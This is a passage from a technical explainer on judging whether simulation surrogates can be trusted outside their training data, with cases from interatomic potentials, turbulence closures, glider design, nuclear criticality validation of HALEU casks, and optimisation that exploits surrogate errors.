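A grade for a whole block of material can hide one atom in unfamiliar surroundings. If the reference arrangements were uniform crystals of 128 atoms, a single atom with a grade of 20 would add only about 0.16 to the grade of a 128-atom block. The program can avoid this by giving each atom its own row and building the reference set from the surroundings of individual atoms. According to *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025), grading atoms individually is more sensitive than grading the whole block, and the MLIP-3 software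 can cut out the unfamiliar surroundings and pass only those atoms to a quantum-mechanical program.

### Thresholds that trigger new calculations

The grade is cheap enough to compute at every step of a simulation, so the program can respond while the run continues:

1. Calculate the grade of the current arrangement.
2. If it is below a chosen threshold, use the potential as it is.
3. If it is above the threshold, run a quantum-mechanical calculation on that arrangement.
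4. Add the result to the training data, refit the potential and carry on.

Podryabinkin and Shapeev tested this on 128 lithium atoms at 300 kelvin, using the grade for the whole block.

| Threshold | Quantum-mechanical calculations | Typical force error (eV/Å) | Largest force error (eV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,712 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 873 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 397 | 0.016 | 0.31 |

They recommend a threshold between 2 and 11. In this material, the grade also roughly indicated the force error, which for 95% of arrangements was between 0.04 and 0.22 eV/Å times the grade.

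Their next test, at lithium's melting temperature, compared ways of deciding when to recalculate. With a fixed potential, atoms came impossibly close together after about 15 picoseconds on average. Recalculating every 100 steps extended this to 150 picoseconds but required 1,500 extra calculations. Using the grade to decide when to recalculate, they simulated half a microsecond without a failure, with about 50 extra calculations.

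They then took a potential trained on solid lithium at 450 K and started a run at 900 K, far above the melting point. The lithium melted after about 200 femtoseconds, and most of the new calculations came in the next 100. The program had no information about the temperature change, and the grade rose because the atoms had moved into positions unlike those in the training data. Without retraining, potentials fitted to solid lithium had force errors of about 12 eV/Å on the liquid, compared with 0.062 after retraining. Descriptors that gave only the element and the number of atoms would have been identical for the solid and the liquid.

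Before predicting a candidate alloy's properties, researchers let its atoms settle into a stable arrangement, and here too the simulation may pass through arrangements missing from the training data. *Accelerating high-throughput searches for new alloys with active learning of interatomic potentials* (2018) uses the grade to detect these arrangements as the atoms settle.

In all these cases the trigger leads to another quantum-mechanical calculation, so the loop narrows only the gap between surrogate and simulator.

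Current software often uses several thresholds. Hodapp and Anciaux (2026), in *AutoPot*, list a common classification in which a grade up to 1 is interpolation, 1 to 2 is accurate extrapolation, 2 to 10 is still reliable, and anything above 10 is risky. Their procedure collects arrangements above a lower threshold for later calculation and is meant to stop the simulation above a higher one. They caution that the grade isn't necessarily a good measure of the true error.

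### Grades for potentials that cover most of the periodic table

Universal potentials, also called foundation potentials, usually have no built-in warning of this kind. In *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) add one that works differently from the determinant method. For each element, they sort the training atoms into clusters according to the potential's internal features. A new atom's grade is its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, allowing for correlations between features, divided by that cluster's threshold. The threshold is the median distance of the training atoms plus three standard deviations.

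Even among the training atoms, between 2% and 5% have grades above 1 under this rule, so an evaluator should expect a few hundred such grades in a simulation of 10,000 ordinary atoms. A cluster of high grades around a crack or a surface would be more informative than the number of them.

Lysogorskiy and colleagues tested whether the grade tracks error by training potentials on 30,000 structures and testing them on held-out structures from the same collection and on structures from a different collection. For each of the three methods, the table gives the rank correlation between the score, averaged over an atom and its neighbours, and the force error on that atom. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and 0 would mean no relation.

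| Method | Same collection | Different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from nearest cluster | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Determinant method, same features, separate clusters | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Disagreement among three networks | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The ensemble ranked errors best, although it takes three times as much computing and its members can still all make the same error. An evaluator who has the resources to run both measures has reason to use both.

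They also tried a version of the features that ranked errors slightly better than the one they chose (correlations of 0.51 and 0.65), but rejected it because it failed a much simpler test. When they stretched crystals of six elements until the neighbours moved beyond the cut-off distance, the features shrank towards zero, a value well inside the training range, so the grade classified the stretched crystals as familiar. A good average correlation doesn't show that a check will detect a particular kind of unfamiliar condition, so trying the check on some obviously strange conditions is worthwhile.

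### Marking where a turbulence closure fails

For turbulent flow, evaluators can sometimes check directly whether the assumptions behind a closure's extra viscosity hold. Ling and Templeton (2015), in *Evaluation of machine learning algorithms*, trained classifiers to mark the points in a simulated flow where any of three assumptions fails:

- **The extra viscosity is never negative.** Turbulence carries momentum from faster air to slower air and never the other way.
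- **It is the same in every direction.** This tends to fail near walls.
- **Turbulent stress is proportional to the local shear.** This may fail where the flow curves.

The classifier was trained on a collection of simple flows, including jets entering a cross-flow, flow over a wavy wall and flow around a cube. Each flow had an ordinary simulation with a closure and a detailed one that resolves most or all of the eddies but takes far more computation. The detailed simulation shows where each assumption fails. The classifier learns to predict those places from local quantities in the ordinary simulation, so it can later mark likely failures in a new flow that has no detailed simulation. These quantities are in a form that doesn't depend on the size or orientation of the object.

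Their slides, *Machine Learning Models for Detection of Regions of High Model Form Uncertainty*, report an error rate of 11% in cross-validation, where they trained on part of the collection and tested on the rest. An earlier marker, which Gorlé and colleagues derived from physical reasoning, had an error rate of 33%. The learned classifier had an advantage because it uses that marker as one of its inputs. According to the abstract of the 2015 paper, the classifiers generalise to flows substantially different from those used in training.

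An overall error rate doesn't show how many failures the classifier misses. If an assumption fails at 10% of points, a classifier that never marks anything misses every failure but is wrong only 10% of the time. Missed failures matter more than false alarms here, especially near the part of the design that determines its performance. The classifier is also a statistical model with its own applicability domain, and a new aircraft may produce flow unlike any jet, cube or wavy wall.

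The 2018 review *Turbulence Modeling in the Age of Data* noted that there was no straightforward way to use such markers to improve predictions. Steiner, Dwight and Viré (2021), in *Classifying regions of high model error within a data-driven RANS closure*, found one for wind farms. The standard closure is adequate in the undisturbed wind but poor in a turbine's wake. They trained a classifier to recognise places that need a correction and multiplied a learned correction by the classifier's output, which runs from 0 to 1, so the correction fades out where the standard closure works.

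A classifier with a single term did well enough, and more complicated ones were not significantly more accurate in training. The corrections also became simpler, with similar or better accuracy, because they no longer had to cancel out over most of the flow. The simulations became slightly less stable, and Steiner and colleagues had to limit the corrections. Their evidence covers three layouts with the same turbine type, incoming wind and ground roughness, so it supports using the method for a new arrangement of those turbines more than for a wind farm on a hillside.

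### Trusting a surrogate along a design's own flight path

A designer can also build the check into the search. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) optimise the wing of a small glider together with how it flies. The glider has to glide as far as possible, land in a short distance or perch at a chosen spot with almost no speed. They predict the forces on the wing with NeuralFoil, a neural network trained to imitate XFoil, an established simulator of airflow around wing sections.

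The force predictions for a given wing depend on two local conditions: its angle to the oncoming air, and the Reynolds number, which reflects the wing's size and speed. A different wing leads to a different best manoeuvre and so to different conditions. Requiring the surrogate to be reliable under every possible condition would reject good wings because of conditions they never meet. Checking a fixed list could miss conditions that they do meet. Affinita and colleagues therefore lay a grid over the possible conditions and, after each change to the wing, select the grid points close to its current flight path. The constraint is

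*c(ψ, sᵢ) ≥ 0.6 for every grid point sᵢ within 0.1 of the flight path*

where *ψ* is the wing's shape, distances are in rescaled units, and *c* is a confidence score between 0 and 1.

NeuralFoil supplies this score. Sharpe and Hansman (2025), in *NeuralFoil*, trained part of the network to predict whether XFoil would converge, meaning that its calculation settles on an answer. They then subtract a penalty for distance from the training data:

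*c = 1/(1 + e^−(q − d²))*

*q* is the network's raw score, and *d* is the distance from the centre of the training data, allowing for correlations. With 25 inputs, *d*² averages about 25 for the training data. If *q* is 30, the confidence is 0.993 when *d*² is 25 but only 0.007 when *d*² is 35. Eighteen of the 25 inputs describe the wing's shape, so the confidence mixes a local check with an ordinary distance measure, and a very odd wing gets a low confidence even under mild flying conditions.

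Affinita and colleagues ran the short-landing task with and without the constraint. Without it, the upper surface of the wing section crossed the lower one, which is physically impossible. The predicted cost was still 17% lower than with the constraint (160 compared with 192), but the confidence had dropped almost to zero. XFoil failed to converge at 92% of the conditions near the flight path, and at the rest the surrogate's median error was 13%. That figure probably understates the problem, since it covers only the few conditions where XFoil converged. With the constraint, the confidence was 0.97 and the median error was 3.5%.

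The constraint still allowed unusual designs. In the main experiments, the short-landing wing nearly doubled in thickness, to 21.7% of its front-to-back width, and acted as an air brake during a nearly vertical descent.

This is good evidence that the constraint kept the search from exploiting the surrogate in this task, but it is not validation in the engineering sense. XFoil generated NeuralFoil's training data, defined its confidence score and served as the reference for the final designs. XFoil can converge on a wrong answer, and Affinita and colleagues report no flights by a real glider.

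### Physics missing from the local record

A design can fail even when every local condition is familiar. A steel rod 2 metres long and 1 cm thick, standing upright with a weight on top, buckles under about 240 newtons, roughly the weight of a large suitcase. The stress in the steel is then about 3 megapascals, around 1% of what ordinary steel can bear. In a basic stress simulation that ignores sideways bending, every cell would be well inside the tested range. Buckling depends on the length of the whole rod, which can't be determined from any single cell.

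Interatomic potentials have a similar limit at the cut-off distance, which was 5 ångströms in the lithium tests. Two atoms with identical neighbours inside that distance get the same grade, even if one of them is 20 ångströms from a charged surface. This hardly matters in lithium metal, because the mobile electrons screen out distant charges, but it could matter a great deal in an ionic material.

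The recorded conditions are also predictions of the simulator. A crash simulator that leaves out the heat produced by deformation will show the metal staying at room temperature. An evaluator comparing that temperature with the test data would find nothing unusual, although the real metal might have become hot enough to soften.

An evaluator can sometimes work out a missing quantity from others that the simulator records. The glider study assumes that the forces on the wing depend only on its current angle and Reynolds number. During a fast perching manoeuvre, they may also depend on how quickly the wing is rotating, because air takes time to separate from the surface. The confidence score doesn't include rotation speed, but an evaluator could extract it from the simulated flight path and compare it with wind-tunnel tests on rotating wings.

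The stress simulation of the bolted panels would produce the same record whether the assembly was wet or dry, so nothing about the seawater can be extracted from it.

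## Comparing designs by the physics they depend on: nuclear criticality

Engineers can test a large object with a small model because two objects can look quite different and still behave alike. For a given shape, the pattern of flow often depends mainly on the Reynolds number, which is speed times length times the fluid's density, divided by its viscosity. A wing measuring 1 metre from front to back has a Reynolds number of about a million in air moving at 15 m/s, and so does a 10 cm copy in water moving at 10 m/s.

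The two wings would be far apart if we compared them by their ranges of length, speed and fluid density. But if no other effect matters, such as bubbles forming in the water, a simulator that puts the separation point too far back on one wing will make the same proportional error on the other. A test of the small wing is therefore good evidence about the simulator's accuracy on the large one.

This works when a few ratios govern the behaviour. Some simulations instead depend on thousands of separately measured quantities, each with its own error. Engineers can then compare two designs by asking whether the same uncertain quantities affect both results. Nuclear engineers have a well-developed method for this, which they use to check that stored or transported fuel cannot sustain a chain reaction.

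### Simulating a chain reaction

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, holds steady if *k* is 1, and grows if *k* is above 1. Anyone who ships nuclear fuel must show that *k* will stay safely below 1, even after an accident such as flooding.

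They usually show this by simulation, and validate the simulator against critical experiments, in which researchers assemble fuel and other materials until the chain reaction just sustains itself. The true *k* is then very close to 1, so the simulator's error, which nuclear engineers call its bias, is easy to calculate. It is harder to find experiments whose bias also applies to the cask.

In 2025, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a guide to this problem, *Sensitivity/Uncertainty Methods for Nuclear Criticality Safety Validation*, written at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The guide attributes most of the bias in modern simulators to nuclear data. These are tables giving the probability that a neutron of a certain energy will split a nucleus, bounce off it or be absorbed, along with the number and energies of the neutrons released. The programs follow neutrons through detailed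 three-dimensional geometry and have had decades of testing. The same program gives different biases with different data tables, which supports the guide's view.

In nuclear criticality simulations, the equations are nearly right and the constants are slightly wrong. The falling-ball simulator's error was in its equation, which left out air resistance, so no value of *g* could fix it.

### Sensitivities

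The sensitivity of *k* to one item of nuclear data, *d*, is the relative change in *k* divided by the relative change in *d*:

*S = (Δk/k) / (Δd/d)*

If *S* is 0.2 and the true value of *d* is 0.5% higher than the table gives, the true *k* is about 0.1% higher than the simulated one.

Sensitivities can reveal dependences that are hard to guess from a drawing. For one experiment with uranium rods in water, the NRC guide gives a total sensitivity of 0.242 for uranium-235 and 0.240 for the hydrogen in the water around the rods. The simulated *k* therefore depends about as much on the data for hydrogen as on the data for uranium-235.

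An engineer can estimate a sensitivity by slightly raising and lowering the amount of a material in the model and rerunning it. But reaction probabilities vary with neutron energy, which simulators may divide into hundreds of bands, so there are thousands of values to test. Programs therefore run a second calculation, called the adjoint, of how much a neutron at each place and energy contributes to later generations. Combining the two calculations gives every sensitivity at once.

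These sensitivities describe only the effects of small changes. A strong neutron absorber can have a sensitivity near zero because it already captures almost every neutron that reaches it, so making it 1% stronger changes little, even though removing it could cause a criticality accident.

### The similarity index

The index *c_k* measures how strongly errors in the nuclear data would push two systems' simulated *k* values in the same direction. If *s_a* lists the sensitivities of the application (the cask, for example) and *s_e* lists those of the experiment, then

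*c_k = s_aᵀCs_e / √[(s_aᵀCs_a)(s_eᵀCs_e)]*

The covariance matrix *C* holds the squared uncertainty of each data item and shows which items are likely to be wrong together. ORNL's *TSUNAMI Utility Modules*, part of the lab's software manual, describes a similarity value of 1 as complete similarity and 0 as none.

Suppose there are only two data items and their errors are independent. Multiplying each uncertainty by a sensitivity gives its effect on *k*.

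| Data item | Uncertainty | Application's sensitivity | Effect on application | Experiment's sensitivity | Effect on experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Second | 4% | 0.1 | 0.4% | 0 | 0% |

The application's total uncertainty is √(0.5² + 0.4²), or 0.64%, and the experiment's is 0.5%. They share only the first item, so

*c_k = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.64 × 0.5) = 0.78*

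The application depends five times as much on the first item as on the second, but the second is so uncertain that it contributes almost as much error. The experiment fully tests the first item but doesn't test the second at all.

Another index, *E*, would not show this. *Investigation of Correlation Methods for use in Criticality Safety* explains that *E* compares the two lists of sensitivities and ignores the uncertainties. In this example *E* is 0.98, which would suggest a nearly perfect match.

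A second experiment with sensitivities (0, 0.3) could fill the gap, but its *c_k* with the application would be 0.62. An evaluator who accepted only experiments with a *c_k* of at least 0.8 would reject both, although together they test everything the application depends on. A method called generalised linear least squares avoids this by using all the experiments to estimate the error in each data item. The NRC guide says significant problems must be resolved before anyone can use it directly to set the bias for a safety case.

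### Where 0.8 and 0.9 come from

The report that introduced these methods to criticality safety in 1999 recommended using at least 20 experiments with a *c_k* of at least 0.8. Later Oak Ridge guidance called experiments above 0.9 "highly similar" and those between 0.8 and 0.9 "marginally similar". In 2006, when there was less experience with the software, NRC staff were stricter and set the threshold for "a very high degree of similarity" at 0.95.

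The NRC guide traces the customary values to studies in which the predicted bias began to change as researchers included less similar experiments. The change generally began between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the system. The guide also mentions a widely cited article that used 0.7 in its worked example, apparently to include more experiments.

Oak Ridge researchers have recently returned to the question of how much similarity is enough. Reed, Karriem and Marshall (2023) examined it in *Assessing the Impact of Sensitivity/Uncertainty-Based Selection Criteria on Computational Bias Prediction*, and Fassino and Marshall (2024) extended it to *E* in *Assessing the Impact of Sensitivity/Uncertainty Selection Criteria on Computational Bias Prediction*. According to the NRC guide, such work has not yet produced a threshold that suits every system.

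If the errors follow a bell curve, a perfect measurement of one experiment leaves a fraction √(1 − *c_k*²) of the application's uncertainty from nuclear data. This fraction is 60% when *c_k* is 0.8, 44% at 0.9 and 31% at 0.95. Even a "highly similar" experiment therefore leaves a substantial part of the uncertainty, although several experiments together can reduce it further.

Kiedrowski (2014) describes a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that selects experiments with similar sources of bias, then uses extreme value statistics to set a conservative allowance for error.

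### The TN-LC cask

Today's commercial reactors in the US use uranium containing up to 5% uranium-235. Many proposed reactors need uranium containing between 5% and 20%, which is called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). At a workshop in 2018, industry representatives worried that there were too few experiments to validate simulations of HALEU shipments, and *Assessment of Existing Transportation Packages for Use with HALEU* later raised the same concern.

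In *UO2 HALEU Transportation Package Evaluation and Recommendations*, Eidelpes, Jarrell and colleagues (2019) considered adapting the TN-LC, a steel and lead cask developed for used reactor fuel, to carry about 1,575 kg of uranium dioxide powder in 56 steel canisters. Each canister would have a coating containing boron, which absorbs neutrons, and plastic foam could fill the space between canisters.

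The rules require *k* to stay below 1 under the worst credible flooding. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are more likely to split uranium-235. In one version with a heavy boron coating, the simulated *k* rose from 0.65 when dry to 0.92 with water in the canisters, although the flooded canisters held only about a third as much uranium as the dry ones.

Eidelpes and colleagues searched for experiments that matched two flooded configurations. The table gives their results as reported in *Gradient-based optimization of nuclear criticality experiments using neural surrogate eigenvalue sensitivities* (Savage, Burnett and Price, 2026). Savage and colleagues also recalculated *k* with their own model of the cask.

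| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Foam density (g/cm³) | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Boron-10 in the coating (g/cm²) | 0.0007 | 0.0702 |
| Simulated *k* | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| Experiments with *c_k* of at least 0.8 | 130 | 0 |
| Experiments with *c_k* of at least 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Both cases have the same fuel, canisters and water, so a distance measure that left out the foam and the boron would treat them as identical. But there are 130 usable experiments for Case 1 and none for Case 2. Only Case 2 stays below 1, so the reassuring result has less experimental support.

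The 0.92 could still be roughly right. The NRC guide lists eight categories of critical experiment, and in each, nuclear data contribute an uncertainty of 0.006 to 0.015 to *k*. If the cask is comparable, errors in the data are unlikely to hide a chain reaction when the calculated *k* is 0.08 below the limit. They matter more for a design closer to the limit. Savage and colleagues say that Eidelpes and colleagues require a penalty on *k* when no experiment exceeds 0.8, which would reduce the amount of fuel a cask with a small margin could carry.

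### Using a surrogate to design a better experiment

Savage and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to design experiments that would match the cask more closely. Each experiment was a 2-metre cube divided into a 64 by 64 grid of bars running from front to back. Each bar could be enriched uranium dioxide, stainless steel, aluminium with boron, or polyethylene.

Calculating sensitivities for every possible arrangement would take far too long, so they trained a neural network to predict them. They generated 5,000 arrangements with a randomised procedure, calculated the sensitivities with the simulator OpenMC, and used 3,000 of the results for training. The network also let them calculate how changing the material at each position would affect *c_k*. For each target, they started from 500 random grids, adjusted them over 2,000 steps and recalculated the best ones in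 OpenMC. They designed an experiment for a dry cask as well as for the two flooded cases.

| Target | *c_k* from the network | *c_k* from OpenMC | *k* of the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry cask | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.972 |
| Case 1 | 0.846 | 0.813 | 1.065 |
| Case 2 | 0.927 | 0.933 | 1.079 |

The network was accurate to within 0.006 for two targets and overestimated the third by 0.032. That error accounts for most of the apparent margin over 0.8 in Case 1, where the new design does not score above the range of 130 existing experiments. Case 2 looks like the real gain, since the earlier search found nothing above 0.8.

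However, the two searches may have measured slightly different things. Oak Ridge defines *c_k* over all nuclides and reactions, but Savage and colleagues used only four: fission in uranium-235, scattering from hydrogen and carbon, and absorption in nickel. They left out absorption in boron, although Case 2 has a hundred times as much boron in its coating as Case 1. Leaving out a reaction can hide a gap in the evidence. In the two-item example, dropping the second item would raise *c_k* from 0.78 to 1. Anyone relying on the 0.933 should first recalculate it with every reaction.

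Savage and colleagues also found that each of the three targets lay partly outside the network's training data. In both flooded cases, slow neutrons accounted for more of the sensitivity to uranium-235 fission than in any training arrangement. In the dry cask, the average neutron energy was lower than in any training arrangement. The network was therefore used to help match systems not quite like any it was trained on. The targets' own sensitivities don't depend on the network, because OpenMC calculated them directly.

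The finished designs stayed inside the training range except in the Case 2 experiment, where the average neutron energy was 677 keV, above the training maximum of 663 keV. The flooded cask that this experiment is meant to represent has an average neutron energy near the bottom of the range, so an engineer comparing the two energies would probably have rejected the match. Savage and colleagues point out that multiplying all of a system's sensitivities by the same factor leaves *c_k* unchanged, and that uranium-235 fission dominates the score, so two systems can score highly while differing in other ways.

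The network's average error was 3.5 times larger on 100 orderly patterns, such as checkerboards and circles, than on ordinary test arrangements. Savage and colleagues recommend adding such patterns to the training data and penalising designs for which the network's predictions are uncertain. The reported scores were recalculated with OpenMC, so they do not contain the network's errors, but nobody has built any of the experiments. The search did not take *k* into account, and the experiment for the dry cask has a *k* below 1, so it could not sustain a chain reaction as designed.

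### Weaknesses of the index

A *c_k* score depends heavily on the covariance matrix, and specialists disagree about how to estimate that matrix. In the worked example, reducing only the second item's uncertainty from 4% to 2% would raise *c_k* from 0.78 to 0.93. The experiment would then pass the higher threshold instead of failing the lower one.

The NRC guide says nobody has reviewed covariance data as thoroughly as the nuclear data themselves. Notes published with one major US data library warn that its covariances overstate the uncertainty in *k*. Overstating every uncertainty by the same proportion would not affect *c_k*, but uneven errors would.

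Comparisons with experiments offer some reassurance about the covariances. For 140 experiments with low-enriched uranium rods in water, the average bias was 0.0004, well below the 0.0068 that the covariances allow for. But such comparisons mainly test the largest uncertainties. In one uranium system in the guide, two kinds of uranium accounted for more than 99% of the total uncertainty from nuclear data. A serious mistake in the covariance of a minor material would barely have changed that total, but it could matter a great deal in a cask containing more of that material.

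The index also leaves out the experiment's measurement uncertainty, which the NRC guide says is 0.1% to 0.5% in *k* for many experiments. If the experiment in the worked example had a measurement uncertainty of 0.5%, the correlation between the application's error and the observed discrepancy would be only 0.55, but *c_k* would still be 0.78. Seo, Abdel-Khalik and Epiney proposed an alternative called ACCRUE in 2021. Savage and colleagues say it accounts for measurement uncertainty, but they used *c_k* because it is more established and researchers had already applied it to HALEU casks.

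Counting similar experiments can be misleading too, because laboratories often reuse equipment, so the experiments can share errors. Peters, Sommer and Stuke (2016), in *Modeling of critical experiments and its impact on integral covariance matrices*, studied three experiments that used the same type of fuel rod in different arrangements. The correlation between the experiments' errors was close to 1 when the researchers assumed that manufacturing deviations were the same for every rod, and about 0 when they assumed that each rod varied independently. Three experiments could therefore provide three independent checks or little more than one, depending on which assumption is correct, and manufacturing records may not show which one is.

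Finally, *c_k* can't reveal mistakes in the model of the cask. If an engineer enters the wrong wall thickness or forgets that water could leak in, the program calculates accurate sensitivities for the wrong cask. A high *c_k* for the dry cask is no evidence about the flooded one. According to the NRC guide, validation tests whether a program can calculate a fully described system, and engineers must defend the description separately.

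### What another field would need

Nuclear engineers can use *c_k* because most of their simulators' error comes from a known list of numbers that every simulation uses. They have published uncertainties for those numbers and programs that calculate thousands of sensitivities at once. Adding this calculation to Oak Ridge's software took several years and millions of dollars. They also have an international handbook of more than 5,000 reviewed critical configurations, described in enough detail for others to simulate.

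Few other fields have all of this. Turbulence closures are a hard case because their errors come largely from the form of the equation. An uncertainty range for the constant 0.09 in the *k–ε* closure would not account for the possibility that no single value works for both flow along a flat wall and separated flow.

Crash simulation may be a better candidate. Engineers could divide a metal's strength into bands of strain rate, as nuclear engineers divide their data into bands of neutron energy, and give each band its own uncertainty. A test in which no part of the metal deforms faster than 1,000 per second would not be sensitive to the faster bands at all. A bracket that reaches 20,000 per second at the edge of one small hole might be only slightly sensitive to them, but their uncertainty would be large. The similarity score would then be low, as in the two-item example, even if the bracket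 and the tested part looked almost the same.

Somebody would still have to estimate the uncertainty in the faster bands with little data. If they extended the Johnson–Cook law and gave it the same narrow uncertainty at every strain rate, the high score would hide the sharp rise in copper's strength at high rates.

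## How optimisation moves designs away from the data

Engineers usually measure a surrogate's accuracy on test designs from the same source as its training data. An optimiser then searches for the design with the highest predicted score, which is rarely typical of that source. The data already include many ordinary designs, so a predicted score above all of theirs usually requires an unusual combination of inputs. The search also favours designs that the surrogate overestimates, because an overestimate raises the predicted score just as real quality does. Overestimates tend to be larger where there are no data to correct them.

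### A search along a straight line

Suppose a design has one adjustable dimension, *x*, and its true performance is 10*x* − *x*², which peaks at 25 when *x* is 5 and falls to 0 when *x* is 10. The engineers don't know this formula. They have tested designs with *x* between 0 and 3, and their surrogate is the best-fitting straight line through the results, 7*x* + 1.5. Its typical error on the tested range is 0.67, small compared with the best tested performance of 21.

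The line keeps rising, so the highest prediction is always at the largest *x* that the search allows.

| Search allowed up to | Predicted performance | True performance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.5 | 21 |
| 5 | 36.5 | 25 |
| 6 | 43.5 | 24 |
| 7 | 50.5 | 21 |
| 10 | 71.5 | 0 |

Extrapolating to any limit between 3 and 7 gives a better design than staying within the data, even though the prediction at 6 is nearly double the true value. Beyond 7, the design is worse than one the engineers already had, and at 10 it is useless. The predictions do not reflect this, because they keep rising by 7 for every unit of *x*.

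The overestimate equals (*x* − 1.5)² − 0.75, where 1.5 is the middle of the data. It is 1.5 at the edge of the data, 19.5 at *x* = 6 and 71.5 at *x* = 10.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, review methods for finding good designs from a fixed set of past results. The basic method is gradient ascent, which starts from a known design and repeatedly takes a step in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

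*new x = old x + η × (slope of the surrogate at old x)*

The line's slope is 7 everywhere, so with *η* set to 0.1, each step adds 0.7 to *x*, and a search that starts at 3 reaches 10 in ten steps. The true slope is 10 − 2*x*, so a search that followed it would settle at 5, where the slope is zero. Kim and colleagues call it "objective hacking" when a search exploits a surrogate's errors in regions without data.

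With many parameters, a search can leave the data without triggering a range or distance check. Suppose a design has 100 independent parameters, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate's score is their sum. Past designs' scores then have a standard deviation of 10. If a search sets every parameter to 1, the score is 100, ten standard deviations above the average. Yet each parameter has an ordinary value, the design is 10 units from the centre of the data, about the same as a typical past design, and its leverage is ordinary too. An evaluator could catch this design by comparing its predicted score with the range of scores in the data.

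Even inside the domain, the best of many noisy scores is usually too high, because it tends to belong to a design with a favourable error. If a thousand equally good designs have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will be about 3.2 standard deviations too high on average.

### Why a good average error is not enough

The straight line's typical error of 0.67 was accurate for the designs the engineers had tested, but it didn't measure the line's error for the design at 10. More data of the same kind wouldn't always help. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by Balkanski and Singer about a family of bowl-shaped functions with values between 0 and 1. A surrogate can learn to predict these functions well on average from a manageable number of samples. Anyone who can evaluate the function wherever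 they like can also find its minimum efficiently. But no method that has only the samples can guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum, and 0.5 is half of the whole range.

A surrogate can have a low average error and still misplace the minimum, because the minimum's position depends on details that the samples are very unlikely to reveal and that barely affect the average error. A combination lock is a more extreme case. If one code in a million opens it, a surrogate that predicts failure for every code is right 99.9999% of the time but doesn't help find the code that works.

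These are worst-case results, and real design problems may be easier. Qian and colleagues also prove that for some kinds of search, including gradient descent on bowl-shaped functions, the surrogate only has to be accurate along the search's path. In the one-parameter example, if the search starts at 3, the surrogate's slope has to be accurate between 3 and 5, but the surrogate could be badly wrong at 0.5 or 9 without affecting the search.

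This gives an evaluator a more useful question than how accurate the surrogate is on average. But the engineers have no measurements along the path between 3 and 5. They could run two or three tests along it before trusting its end point, and would probably learn more from these than from the same number of tests at random positions.

### Molecule generators and their control models

In *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, Renz and colleagues (2019) looked for the same problem in programs that generate molecules. They split measurements of activity against a protein into two halves, trained an optimisation model on one half, and used a generator to search for molecules that this model scored highly. They also trained two control models of the same type, one on the same half with a different random seed and one on the other half.

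As the search continued, the optimisation model's scores rose well above those of both control models. All three models had been trained for the same task, so there was no reason to trust the optimisation model's scores over the others. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generator was partly exploiting quirks of the optimisation model and its training data.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) disputed this explanation in *Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules*. They found that the models gave different predictions for molecules from the original data even before any search. Splitting a small dataset in two can produce two noticeably different models, so a molecule that scores highly on one tends to score lower on the other. When they used predictive models that agreed more closely from the start, the generated molecules scored highly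 on both the optimisation and control models.

The reply suggests separating the two causes by comparing the gap between the models' scores on held-out molecules with the gap on generated ones. Suppose the optimisation model scores some held-out molecules at 0.9 and the control scores them at 0.6. If generated molecules also score 0.9 and 0.6, the search hasn't widened the gap. If they score 0.9 and 0.3, half of the gap appeared during the search. Without the held-out comparison, an evaluator would attribute the whole gap to the search.

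Langevin and colleagues make a good case that the original experiment overstated the generator's role, but neither experiment measured whether the generated molecules were active. Control models trained on similar data can share an error, as the protein-structure programs did, so their agreement is weaker evidence of activity than an assay would be.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, consider the risk greater when the model that judges the molecules also supplies the score for the search. Their example is docking programs, which place a molecule in a protein's pocket and score the fit. Scores from the widely used program Vina correlate strongly with molecular size, so a generator can improve them by adding atoms. Rerunning the best designs in the same simulator would not expose this weakness, because it lies in the simulator itself. Liu and Liu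 recommend comparing scores with those of reference or random molecules, allowing for size, and inspecting how the molecule sits in the pocket.

Some generated molecules work. Liu and Liu cite a 2019 project in which researchers confirmed two AI-designed inhibitors of the protein DDR1 in cell tests, and one also behaved well in mice. Rentosertib, a drug candidate for lung scarring that came from an AI-based discovery programme, has reached a published phase 2a trial. However, both examples come from the same industrial group, and most papers on molecule generators report only computational results. There are too few measurements to estimate the real pass rate for generated molecules.

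### Laser pulses for fusion

In inertial confinement fusion, lasers compress a small fuel pellet until its atoms fuse. The result depends on the pulse shape, or how the laser's power changes over a few nanoseconds. In *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026) trained a generator that takes a pellet and a desired result and produces a pulse shape. They used a million runs of the fusion simulator LILAC and a surrogate model of LILAC with an average error of 1.4%.

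Searching without a generator for the 12 numbers that describe a pulse often produced pulses unlike the surrogate's training data, and the surrogate's predictions for them were unreliable. The generator instead learned both to reproduce known pulses and to produce pulses that the surrogate predicted would achieve the requested result.

A generative model stayed close to known pulses when it generated pulses for a group of pellets missing from its training data. The average distance to the nearest training pulse was 0.705, compared with 0.713 for ordinary test pulses. About 5% of the generated pulses were further away than the 95th percentile of the test pulses, as expected if there were no drift.

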